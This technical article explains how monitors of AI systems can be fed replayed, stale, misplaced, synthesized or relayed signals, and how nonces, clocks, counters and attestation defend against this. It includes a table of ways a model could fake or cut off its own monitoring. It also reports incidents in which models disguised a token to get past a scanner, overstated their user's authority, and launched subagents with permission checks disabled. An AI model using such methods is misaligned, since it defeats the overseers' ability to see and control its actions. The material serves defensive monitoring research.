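# Liveness and freshness checks for monitors of AI systems against replayed signals

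## What AI monitors read, and how a signal can be false

People who run AI systems supervise them with monitors, which are programs, models or people that read signals from a system to notice misbehaviour or faults. Most of these signals fall into three groups. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Agent telemetry is the record of an AI agent's model calls, tool calls, tool results and effects on files, networks and accounts. A monitor can run without software errors and still miss what the system is doing, because the signal it receives is old, belongs to another task or never came from the system. Presenting a genuine past signal as a current one is called replay. Engineers in network security and industrial control have worked on defences against replay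 for decades, but the problem has had much less attention in AI.

The best-known replay against a monitor is part of Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from its code. The code infects the industrial controllers that operate the valves around the centrifuges. In each controller, it sits between the legitimate control program and the electrical signals that come in from sensors and go out to valves. It passes the live signals through until certain process conditions occur. Then it records 21 seconds of sensor values and plays them in a loop for the rest of the attack, while it closes valves so that gas keeps flowing into the centrifuges but cannot get out, which raises the pressure. The control-room screens and any software alarm routines receive the loop, so the screens show normal operation.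 The legitimate control program keeps running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer have any effect. It is not known how many controllers at Natanz the code infected.

As Langner points out, the later and more famous version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors, did not record and replay readings, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the controller's normal program. Only that program refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory, so any display would have kept showing the last normal reading while the rotors went from 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 or, in another run, down to 120. A frozen reading was enough because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, whereas the pressure attack needed a recording because operators expect pressure to vary. Many AI monitors resemble the rotor display, since their alarms are silent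 for hours on an ordinary day and that silence is easy to fake.

### From hidden state to probe score

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any one layer every token has its own list of activations, its hidden state. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score, for example for deception or dangerous content. The simplest kind is linear:

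s = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, a list of perhaps several thousand activations. The weights w are a list of the same length, which the developers obtain by training on labelled examples. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding a constant b, the bias, gives the score s. A logistic function then usually maps s to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alert if that value exceeds a threshold. For an example with only three activations, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The products are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, so s = 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The logistic function maps 0.6 to about 0.65, so the probe would raise an alert if the threshold were 0.5.

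The formula has no term for time, the user or the machine, so an h recorded last month gives exactly the same score today as it did then.

Probes of this general kind are in commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in Google's user-facing versions of Gemini. Their linear baseline averages w·h over all tokens in a prompt, then adds b. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifier models. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screen the model's internal activations, then send suspicious traffic to a second classifier for the decision.

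Some newer probes have memory. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. It updates an internal summary u at every token and computes w·u + b, so each score depends on the whole conversation so far. With a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set. Memory changes the replay problem only slightly. An old session replayed from its first token still yields its old scores. An old stretch spliced into the middle of a new session would probably score differently from the original, but the training labels concern harm, so they don't train the probe to flag the splice.

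A good deal of ordinary software sits between the hidden state and the score. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that runs probes inside the engines that serve models to many users at once. Such an engine stacks tokens from different requests into one large table. The assignment of rows to requests changes at every step, and other requests reuse vacated slots, so the library has to work out each time which request and token position every row belongs to. An error there would give the probe a genuine, current hidden state from somebody else's conversation. Khatri also warns that in one popular engine, the layers of Llama-type models return two tables of numbers. A program that takes only the first would capture just one component of the hidden state that the probe learned from, and the probe would still return a score.

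### From written reasoning to a verdict

A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model given instructions in plain language. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes prompting a model this way and probing activations as the two common approaches to monitoring AI outputs with other AI systems. The monitored model writes its reasoning, and the runtime stores the text. The runtime is the ordinary software around a model that runs its tools, passes results back and writes logs. Another program then pastes the stored text into the monitor's prompt, and the monitor returns a verdict.

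*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a template that gives the monitor a question, the correct answer and the agent's solution between two markers. ("Looped" refers to a model design, not to replay.) The monitor has to decide whether the agent relied on a hint from the user. The template supplies no time, session number or other evidence of where the solution came from, so the monitor has to take the text on trust.

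*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the same set-up in symbols. X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the model's answer or action, and Y the property that the monitor is looking for. The paper's conditions for successful monitoring depend on I(Z;O|X), the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much Z reveals about O beyond what X already reveals. If Z comes from an unrelated earlier session, it reveals nothing further about O, so the quantity is zero and a monitor gains nothing from reading Z. But the quantity describes a population of runs, so a monitor with a single transcript cannot compute it and can only judge whether the reasoning seems to fit the rest of the transcript. Some monitors receive the reasoning without the action, so they cannot compare the two.

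Developers rely on chains of thought to monitor AI systems. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that reading them has been an effective way to detect misaligned behaviour in training and deployment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors with access only to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. An operator therefore loses more when the chain of thought is false than when a less informative signal is.

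### From tool call to log entry

An AI agent acts by writing tool calls. For example, a coding agent runs a test suite by writing the tool's name and the command in a fixed format. The runtime parses this text, checks permissions, executes the command and collects the output. It then returns the output to the model and writes a log entry with the session, time, command and result. The entry goes to a store where a monitor can read it.

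So the monitor reads what the runtime recorded, which is normally but not necessarily what happened. Delivery can cause further problems. Khatri's library, for instance, can send probe results to a remote server from a background process. If a delivery fails, the library retries after increasingly long pauses and, if the retries also fail, saves the record in a local file. An accurate record may therefore arrive late. It can also arrive twice if the server received the first copy but the acknowledgement was lost.

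OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind in internal use. It reads the agent's full sequence of steps, or trajectory, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI built it after an internal model had taken sequences of steps that each looked acceptable but together amounted to something nobody would have approved. Anthropic also monitors its internal deployments, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports what the monitoring caught.

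### Stale, looped, misplaced, synthesized and relayed signals

A stale signal was once current but has stopped updating. For example, a dashboard might show a probe score of 0.03 for a coding agent, even though the process that copies activations to the probe hung forty minutes ago. The score is based on the last activations the process delivered.

A looped signal is a stretch of genuine past signal that plays over and over. For example, an intruder could store the activations from ten minutes of harmless email drafting and feed them to the probe repeatedly while the model writes malware. The probe's score varies as a live score would, so a loop is harder to spot than a frozen value.

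A misplaced signal is genuine and may be only a second old, but it belongs to another task, user or model. For example, the runtime might file reasoning about a holiday itinerary under a session where an agent was editing payroll records, and a reader model might then approve that reasoning.

A synthesized signal never came from the process it appears to describe. For example, a log may record a test run with 42 passes when no test ran. Convincing fakes of this kind are easy to produce. To train their probe, Alfano and colleagues had a language model invent tool responses for environments that existed only as descriptions. What the probe learned from these sessions largely carried over to real, executable environments within the same project, so the invented responses were evidently close enough to real ones for the probe to learn from, although long sessions could drift into contradictions.

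A relayed signal is live and genuine, unlike a replayed or fabricated one, but it comes from the wrong system. For example, an auditor sends an unpredictable prompt to the model that a company says it runs for its customers. The company's gateway forwards the prompt to a better-behaved model on another server and returns that model's reply, along with its real activations. A check that only tests whether the answer is recent will accept this signal.

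### Why a valid signature does not stop replay

The obvious remedy for false records is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature t from the message m. Anyone with the matching public key K can then run Verify(K, m, t), which returns true or false. If an attacker without the secret key alters even one character of m, the check returns false, and the attacker cannot compute a new t that would pass.

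The check Verify(K, m, t) takes only a key, a message and a signature as inputs, so a signature that is valid on Monday is still valid on Thursday and will be next year. Suppose a runtime signs the entry "all permission checks passed" for a harmless job on Monday, and on Thursday someone presents the same entry and signature as the record of a different job. The signature is still valid, but it shows only that the key holder signed these words at some point, unless the words contain something that ties them to Thursday's job and the verifier checks for it. One option is a nonce, an unpredictable value used once, which the verifier sends out and expects back in the reply.

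A signature also does not protect against a dishonest or compromised signer. If the runtime holds the signing key, whoever controls the runtime can sign an invented record as easily as a real one.

### Freshness and liveness

Freshness means that a signal was produced after a known moment. Liveness means that the signal path and the monitor are working now and connected to the running system. Either property can hold without the other.

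A monitor can stop working while the records it should read stay fresh. For example, a company's agents might write an accurate, signed log entry within a second of each action. If the reader model that should examine these entries crashed on Tuesday, the alert page would look the same as it did on Monday, because a crashed monitor raises no alarms. How visible such a failure is depends on the design. In the serving tests that Alfano and colleagues ran, users received each piece of text only after its probe score had arrived, so a failed probe would have stopped the service and somebody would have complained. Khatri's library lets operators choose to let generation continue without the probe's result if the probe takes too long.

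Suppose the monitor works perfectly and passes every test of its operation, but the network was down for an hour and the sender is working through the backlog. The monitor is connected to the running system, but the record it is reading is an hour old, and the agent may have done a great deal since then. Checking the age of the records would reveal this problem, which a test of the monitor would miss.

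### Who or what could make a signal false

The table separates four causes of false signals because they differ in skill and in what they can reach. For each cause, it gives one way to produce each kind of false signal. Only the two Stuxnet entries describe something attackers are known to have built. The others are inferences from how monitoring systems work.

| Signal | Software fault | Outsider | Operator with a motive | The model itself |
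|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | A copying process hangs | Malware stops the updates (Stuxnet, rotor speed) | Staff leave a broken feed alone because repair would slow the service | An agent kills the logging process |
| Looped | A faulty retry routine resends one batch again and again | Malware plays back a recording (Stuxnet, pressure) | A company shows an auditor the same clean hour repeatedly | An agent with write access keeps copying old entries forward |
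| Misplaced | Rows of a batch go to the wrong request | An intruder swaps session numbers | A company files harmless sessions under a risky customer's name | An agent logs its actions under another session |
| Synthesized | A simulator from testing stays connected | An intruder writes log entries | Staff invent records for an inspection | A model writes reasoning for the reader's benefit |
| Relayed | A load balancer sends the check to a healthy copy | An intruder forwards the check to a clean machine | A company routes audits to a tamer model | An agent passes the check to another instance |

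A model has more control over some signals than others. It writes its own chain of thought, but it can alter telemetry only if its tools and permissions give it access to the logs. Activations travel from the serving engine to the probe by a route the model does not control, unless it has gained access to the server running the engine.

Software faults are probably the most common cause, though hard numbers are scarce. Khatri tested a probe that took a tenth of a second per activation, with a waiting queue of four, and it could not keep up with a small model on a laptop. Under the two settings that discard the overflow, the library lost 529 and 505 of 1,008 activations per run, while text generation was unaffected. A third setting lost nothing but slowed generation by 53%. This was a bench test with a deliberately slow probe, and the library counted every loss. It still shows that a monitor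 can miss half its signal without users noticing, and that an operator can avoid a large slowdown by accepting that loss.

Outsiders have used replayed signals to attack industrial monitors, as with Stuxnet. There appear to be no public cases of a comparable attack on an AI monitor's signals, or of an AI company feeding false signals to an auditor or regulator. This is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful replay leaves a normal-looking record.

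No one has reported a model replaying old signals to its monitor, but models have done related things. In one incident OpenAI describes, a model's attempt to use an authentication token ran into a scanner. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Another incident came closer to cutting off a monitor's signal. A model with many hung processes issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which could have included any logger running under the same account. The command timed out without effect, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

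Anthropic reports similar behaviour from Mythos 5.1 during internal use. On rare occasions, the model got past a safety classifier or a malfunctioning permission check, sometimes by claiming more authority from the user than it had. Even more rarely, it started subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These actions served the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. However, the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Freshness checks can detect replayed authorizations but not overstated ones, where the record is genuine and recent but contains a false statement.

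### Whether anyone has tested replay on AI monitors

No published experiment seems to record a probe's inputs during a harmless session, replay them during a harmful one and measure whether the replay is detected. There also seems to be no such test of replaying old reasoning to a reader model. Researchers have tested replayed tool results, but as attacks on the agent, not on a monitor.

Some work on AI monitors uses "replay" in another sense, for testing whether a monitor detects bad behaviour in a true signal. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made on Beam. They found that their probe reduced the estimated rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. They replayed the text of the attacks, and the probe read the activations that Beam computed from that text, as it would for any other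 input. OpenAI put its agent back into situations where it had misbehaved, this time under the new trajectory monitor, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The agent acted anew and did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

The result of the missing experiment is predictable for a linear probe, which would give replayed activations the same score as before. Reader models are harder to predict. A reader model might well flag reasoning about holiday plans in a payroll session. It would have much less evidence of a replay if the old reasoning came from the same kind of job, since "run the tests, fix the failing one, commit" would suit thousands of coding sessions equally well.

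## Nonces, clocks, counters and epochs: proving that a record is recent

A signature never expires by itself, so a verifier can detect old records only if the signed message contains something that goes out of date. Engineers have worked out several ways to do this for remote attestation, in which a machine gives a distant verifier signed evidence of its own state. *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023, describes the general design. A machine called the attester collects and signs the evidence, the verifier examines it and issues a result, and a relying party acts on that result. In AI monitoring, the attester could be the server that runs the model and its probe, the verifier a small program in front of the monitor, and the relying party whoever operates the monitor.

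Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and can sign such evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, explains how the chip records what software a machine has loaded. It has registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is a measurement, usually a fingerprint of a program that is about to run. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two strings. Each new value depends on the one before, so the final value reflects every measurement and their order. The TPM reports its registers in a quote. To produce one, it hashes the selected registers together, adds bytes supplied by the caller, called qualifying data, and signs the whole with an attestation key that stays inside the chip. The verifier then compares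 the register hash with a reference value for approved software. The register hash stays the same as long as the machine runs the same software, so only the qualifying data can prove that the quote is recent.

### Clocks

The simplest proof of recency is a timestamp. The attester reads its clock, includes the time in the evidence, signs it and sends it. The verifier accepts the evidence if

t_check − t_sign < threshold

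where t_sign is the time in the evidence and t_check is the time on the verifier's own clock. With a threshold of 10 seconds, a log entry signed at 12:00:00 would pass at 12:00:04 and fail at 12:01:00. The verifier doesn't have to send anything first, so timestamps suit one-way streams such as agent telemetry. The threshold must cover delivery time and the largest permitted difference between the two clocks. During those 10 seconds anyone who has captured the entry can replay it, unless the verifier also remembers which entries it has accepted.

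A timestamp is reliable only if the attester's clock is. The IETF points out that many trusted execution environments (isolated parts of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to read or alter) have no clock of their own. They cannot rely on a clock outside them. If an operator sets a server's clock one day ahead while the server runs a harmless job, the server will sign records that look fresh the next day, when it may be running something else.

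### Nonces

With a nonce, the attester needs no clock. The verifier sends the nonce to the attester, which includes it in the evidence, signs it and replies. In a TPM quote, the nonce goes into the qualifying data. If the signature is valid and the returned nonce matches the one sent, the attester signed after the verifier generated the nonce. If the verifier measures two seconds on its own clock between sending the nonce and receiving the reply, the signature is at most two seconds old.

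Using a nonce requires an extra message, and the verifier needs memory to track every nonce still waiting for a reply. In *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests*, Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can exploit this by requesting many nonces and never answering. Their draft standard, for devices that apply for digital certificates, recommends short nonce lifetimes and a cap on outstanding nonces.

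The extra message would be a problem for activation probes that score every token. If the signer waited for a new nonce for each score and a round trip took 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 20 seconds longer. An operator would more likely use one nonce per batch of scores. The nonce would then show that the signer signed the batch recently, but not when it computed each score.

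### Epoch identifiers

A company with thousands of servers may not want to send each of them a separate nonce. It can instead have one distributor send the same identifier to all attesters and verifiers at regular intervals. Each new identifier starts a new epoch. An attester includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and a verifier accepts the evidence if the identifier is current or only slightly old. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the memory a verifier needs doesn't grow with the number of attesters.

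Messages take time to arrive, so the verifier usually keeps a window of recent identifiers. If a new one goes out every 10 seconds and some machines receive it 30 seconds later than others, the window has to include about three earlier identifiers. *Epoch Markers*, a draft IETF standard (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), describes the resulting trade-off. A verifier with a short window rejects honest evidence from distant machines, but a long window lets an attester create evidence while in a good state and release it after that state has changed, as long as the epoch is still acceptable.

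Attackers can also target the distribution of epoch identifiers. The IETF document describes how someone who can tamper with the identifiers could hold every participant in one epoch. Dropping the identifiers sent to a single machine leaves it in an old epoch. Delaying those sent to a verifier can make it accept old evidence as current, even though the attester has since been compromised. Signatures on the identifiers prevent tampering, and a transport that detects gaps exposes dropped messages, but neither prevents delay. Someone who steals the distributor's signing key can issue identifiers that every verifier will accept.

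Birkholz and colleagues include two variants that reduce overhead further. For machines with slow connections, the distributor can deliver a list of identifiers in advance, which the machine uses one by one. This weakens the proof, since a machine that already holds tomorrow's identifiers can sign records today that appear to be from tomorrow. For large verification services, they propose a token of 44 to 64 bytes that contains the time and a code computed with a secret key. All the service's servers share the key, so any of them can check a token issued by another without storing it. But a server that doesn't store past tokens can't detect a reply repeated within the permitted period, so it needs another check if each reply should count only once.

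### Sequence counters

Counters appear in the IETF's document only as one possible form of epoch identifier, but a sender can also use a counter to number its own records. The sender adds one for each record and signs the number with the content. The receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects any record that does not exceed it. After accepting record 500, it rejects a replay of record 212 or a second copy of record 500. If record 503 arrives next, the receiver can tell that 501 and 502 are missing. If signed records are played in a loop, the receiver rejects them when the loop restarts.

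A counter proves the order of records but not their age. The sender could sign record 501 on Monday, hold it back until Thursday and present it as the next record, and its number would still be correct. The receiver also needs a clock, a nonce or an epoch identifier to determine when the record was signed.

Counters require memory at both ends that survives restarts. If a server restarts, begins again at 1 and the receiver accepts the reset, someone with recordings from before the restart could replay them from record 1 onwards. To prevent this, the sender can choose a new random session name after each restart and sign it with every number, and the receiver can refuse names from earlier sessions. Network delays and retries, such as those in Khatri's library, can also deliver record 498 after record 500, so a strict receiver would discard a genuine record. Birkholz and colleagues recommend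 that receivers define how much reordering they will tolerate. They also warn that a single counter for many senders can lead to false rejections, while a separate count for each sender takes more resources. Call identifiers and version numbers for a tool's state apply similar tracking to individual actions.

### What a matching nonce assumes

A correct reply to a nonce supports the conclusion that the record is recent only if several things are true:

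1. Nobody could predict the nonce before the verifier sent it.
2. The signature covers the nonce and the content together.
3. The verifier compares the returned nonce with the one it sent.
4. Nobody who wants to replay old content has the signing key.
5. The attester measured the content after the nonce arrived.

The first four establish that the key holder signed this content recently. The fifth is also needed to conclude that the content describes the machine's current state.

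Suppose a verifier used the date as its nonce. Someone with access to the TPM on Monday could generate quotes with it for the next four dates and submit each on its day, regardless of the machine's state by then. In a web-standards design review, Thomson (2025) noted that an attacker with temporary access to a TPM could prepare replies in advance unless they had to contain fresh randomness from the server. Tschofenig and colleagues require at least 64 bits of randomness and forbid reuse. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit values, so an attacker with a million prepared replies would have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of having the right one.

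The signature has to cover both the nonce and the log entry, because an attacker can otherwise pair a new nonce with an old entry. For example, a runtime could return the new nonce alongside Monday's signed log entry. The nonce would match and the entry's signature would be valid, but nothing would connect the two. The draft by Tschofenig and colleagues therefore requires the nonce to be inside the signed evidence and forbids placing it elsewhere in the request.

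It can be hard to decide what else the signature should cover. In slides for a security symposium, Sardar (2026) listed seven values or combinations of values that a server could sign to bind its evidence to an encrypted connection. Sardar rated all the example implementations vulnerable. One was for Meta's AI, and the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it extensively, but without formal methods (mathematical proofs of a protocol's properties).

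Anyone who has the signing key can sign old content again with the new nonce, so they don't need to replay an old signature. For example, a coding agent might have command-line access to the server where the logging program keeps its key in an ordinary file. If the agent's account can read that file, the agent can produce a fresh signature for any log entry. The IETF's design assumes that the part of the machine that measures and signs is isolated from the part it measures. This isolation can range from separate processes under one operating system to special hardware that resists physical attacks.

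The condition that the measurement came after the nonce is the hardest to check from outside. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a system relies on an earlier check of something that may have changed since. Suppose a server measures a model file as it loads it at 08:00 and extends a TPM register with the result. At 11:00 an administrator replaces the weights in memory, and no program measures them again. At 14:00 the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs it together with the register value from 08:00, and the quote passes every test.

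The IETF gives a similar example, in which a device stores values from start-up until it has a network connection and receives a nonce. It leaves it to the signer to make sure that such values are still fresh. A verifier can ask the attester to report how old the measurement was when it signed, and then check

(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_measure) < threshold

The verifier measures the first difference on its own clock, and the attester measures and reports the second on its own, so the clocks need not agree. In the example, suppose the verifier sent the nonce at 14:00:00, the server signed at 14:00:01, and the verifier checked the reply at 14:00:02. The first difference is 2 seconds and the second is 21,601 seconds, just over six hours, so the quote would fail with any threshold below that. But the verifier has to trust the attester's report of the measurement's age, and a dishonest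 attester can say the measurement is one second old.

Measuring more often shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The IETF acknowledges that a machine's state can always change right after the machine produces evidence, so freshness checks can only narrow the interval to one the relying party will accept.

### The Veraison gap

Developers can also forget to compare the nonces. Sokolov found such an omission in Project Veraison, a community-maintained, open-source reference implementation of the IETF's verifier role. Veraison generates a nonce at the start of each session and includes it in the signed result at the end. It has a separate module, called a scheme, for each type of evidence. The tpm-enacttrust scheme checked the quote's signature and register hash but never read the qualifying data, where the attester puts the nonce. The nonce in the result was Veraison's own copy, so a reader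 could easily mistake it for proof that the evidence had been checked for freshness.

Sokolov came across the gap while testing evidence about AI agents' actions, using a demonstration record of a single tool call. One TPM register held a hash of the call's outcome, and three others held stand-in measurements of the firmware, bootloader and operating system kernel. Given the hash of these four registers as its reference value, Veraison rated a correct quote "affirming". When Sokolov measured a different outcome into the register or changed one byte of the signed data, Veraison returned "contraindicated", so its checks on content and signature worked. In an earlier experiment, Sokolov's own minimal verifier had also rejected replayed quotes as expired. Veraison's scheme had no such check, and a search of its source code for "nonce" and for the name of the qualifying-data field found nothing.

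Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes. A second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, had the same omission, while the three schemes for other platforms compared the nonce. Veraison's general framework left the comparison to the individual schemes.

The fix adds one line of code that copies the qualifying data from the quote into the set of facts that Veraison's policies can use. It also adds a short policy that compares that value with the session's nonce and marks the evidence "contraindicated" if they differ. Before comparing them, the policy has to convert one of the values, because Veraison writes the two nonces in slightly different text encodings and a direct comparison would reject many fresh quotes.

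With both parts installed, Sokolov submitted a valid quote to the session it belonged to, and Veraison rated it "affirming". Veraison rated the same bytes "contraindicated" when they were submitted to a new session with a different nonce. Both published results come from the repaired version. Sokolov lists no result file for a replay against the original version, so the evidence that the original would accept a replay is mainly its source code. That evidence is strong, because code cannot reject a value it never reads. The finding about parsec-tpm is based only on reading the code.

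Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available to policies and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The proposal does not include the policy that makes the comparison, so operators would apparently still have to install one themselves.

These tests used a software TPM emulator, so they do not show how well a physical chip protects its key or measurements. This hardly affects the finding about the nonce, because the scheme would have skipped the same comparison for a quote from a real chip. Operators of any monitor can check for the same fault by resubmitting an accepted record in a new session and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

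Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit lets AI agents verify one another and can check a nonce for freshness on request. *ADR 0009* (2025), a record of the design decision, describes a 16-byte nonce that the responding agent includes in the message it signs. The verifier rejects a reply with the wrong value. Requesting the nonce check also makes the verifier ignore stored results from earlier checks. Without it, a caller may receive a stored result, which is faster but does not show the other agent's present state. The toolkit has no freshness checks based on timestamps or epochs. It also lets third parties vouch for an agent, but does not yet support signatures on these endorsements. The design record reports no tests of the nonce against replay.

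### A signed probe score

One record can combine these methods. Suppose a company runs an activation probe on every request to its model, and an outside verifier wants proof that the scores are current. For each request, the verifier sends a nonce and receives a record with the fields below. The server's signature covers all of them.

| Field | Example | What the verifier checks | What the check detects |
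|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A random 128-bit value | It equals the value sent 0.4 seconds ago | A record from Monday presented on Thursday |
| Model version | A hash of the weights file | It is on the approved list | A record that names another model |
| Request hash | A hash of the user's text | It equals the verifier's own hash of that text | A record from another request |
| Counter | 1,842 | The last accepted number was 1,841 | Repeated or missing records |
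| Probe score | 0.03 | It is below the alert threshold | A score that calls for an alert |

Suppose a user asks for malware. An intruder has altered the program that copies activations to the probe, so the probe receives stored activations from an hour of harmless email drafting. The probe works correctly and returns 0.03. The signing program adds the new nonce, the approved model version, the hash of the malware request and the number 1,842, then signs the record, which passes every check.

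The checks do not detect this because the server can fill in every field except the score without running the model on the request. It can copy the nonce, look up the version, hash the text and add one to the counter. The checks establish that the key holder signed this record within the last 0.4 seconds and attached this score to this request, but not that the activations came from the request. Stuxnet inserted its recording at a similar point, so a legitimate control program that signed its pressure readings would have put fresh signatures on the recording.

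The model version is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sokolov (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, that a signature does not show what software was running. If the server measures the weights file into a TPM register and adds a quote, the version is no longer just a label supplied by the signing program. Sokolov demonstrated the principle with a software TPM and a stand-in value for the model. The simple verifier in that experiment rejected the quote when the stand-in changed or when an old quote was replayed under a new nonce. A measurement of real weights would still be vulnerable to the replacement at 11:00 in the earlier example.

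The same limits apply to the other signals. If the record contains a hash of the chain of thought instead of a score, the signature proves only when the runtime signed the hash. The model may have written the text days earlier, or not at all. A signed log entry about 42 passing tests proves only that the runtime recently recorded 42 passes. Sokolov notes that binding an outcome to a machine's state protects the link between them but does not prove that the model produced the outcome.

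A better design would run the model, apply the probe and sign the score inside one isolated environment, so that an intruder in the surrounding software could no longer swap the activations between the model and the probe. The verifier would also need evidence that the environment contained the right program and received the right request. Another approach is to make the nonce affect the computation, for example by using it as the random seed for sampling the model's answer.

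### Attestation keys and physical access

Hardware protection keeps the key out of reach of ordinary software, but the hardware's owners still have physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers published two physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors. WireTap recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX. TEE.fail worked on newer servers and affected Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which cloud companies use to isolate whole virtual machines. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Both attacks require physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of these products' protection.

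With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign any new nonce together with any measurement. The evidence may come from a machine with no isolation at all, and a verifier that checks only the evidence cannot detect this. Longer nonces, shorter thresholds and stricter counters would not help, because the attacker answers each challenge live and correctly. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. One stolen key may also be enough to answer challenges for many machines if the verifier accepts any genuine processor of that type. A verifier can limit this by keeping a list of the individual processors it expects, but that does not help if the stolen key belongs to one of them.

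How much this matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A remote intruder or a misbehaving model normally cannot attach equipment to a server, so hardware attestation still makes their attacks considerably harder. An AI company that runs its own data centre has staff next to the machines every day. If an auditor worries that the company itself may be falsifying the records, the auditor also needs some control over the building, such as inspections, tamper-evident seals on the servers, or a host that the company does not control.

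## Real records used in the wrong task or at the wrong time

A record can be genuine, unaltered and one second old, and still not apply to the task a program uses it for. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. In one session the agent looks up order 1837, and the shop's system returns the correct status. A fault in the runtime delivers that reply to another session, where the agent is supposed to cancel order 2941. The agent there treats the reply as part of its own task and cancels order 1837 instead. A signature on the reply would have been valid, because the shop's system did send it.

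Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a case like this to define what they call tool-result misbinding. They write r for a tool result and C for the context in which an agent uses it, meaning the task, the state of the outside world and the point the work has reached. Then

B(r, C) = 1 if r is valid for use in C, and 0 otherwise.

Let r_s be the status of order 1837. It came from C_s, the session where it was requested, so B(r_s, C_s) = 1. Using the same text in the cancellation session, C_t, gives B(r_s, C_t) = 0.

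No runtime can observe the whole of C, so it cannot compute B directly. Instead, engineers use context binding: they attach a few fields to each record to stand in for its context, and compare those fields before anyone relies on the record. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) lists seven such fields for an agent's request for permission: the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the execution context, the policy version, a nonce and a time. Leaving one out makes misuse possible. Without the identity, for example, another agent could reuse the proof of permission. The paper's prototype does not yet bind the execution context.

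### The ReplayBench tests

Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark, ReplayBench, to measure how often agents act on misplaced results. Each trial has a source run and a target run. In the source run, an agent calls a tool and receives a real result. The benchmark stores that result and delivers it unchanged to the agent in the target run while that agent is waiting for a result of its own. The agent then continues as it chooses. Afterwards, a separate program inspects the sandbox, and the error rate is the share of valid trials that left the sandbox in a wrong state.

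The benchmark covers 19 scenarios, from email and banking to smart homes, and four types of failure. The stored result can reach the target run by three routes: recovery from a database, redelivery from a message queue, or a resumed session that restores cached data. The last column of the table below gives the mean error rate over all scenarios and routes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the only model Zhi and colleagues ran on the full set.

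| Failure | Example from file sharing | Error rate, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | An approval to share one report arrives in a task about another report | 0.954 |
| Stale context | An approval arrives again after someone has revoked it | 1.00 |
| Duplicate | An approval arrives again after the agent has already shared the report | 1.00 |
| Wrong order | An approval arrives again after a later cancellation | 1.00 |

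The main experiment tested only wrong-task replay. It combined eight models, three agent frameworks (the software libraries that run an agent) and seven scenarios into 168 settings, with ten trials each. The mean error rate was 0.649, and in 64 settings every trial ended in an error. Average error rates ranged from 0.019 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.967 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but all three framework averages were between 0.607 and 0.686. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of framework for less than 1%. Almost every replayed result reached the agent, and the execution layer allowed nearly all the resulting wrong actions, so the outcome depended on whether the model relied on the replayed result.

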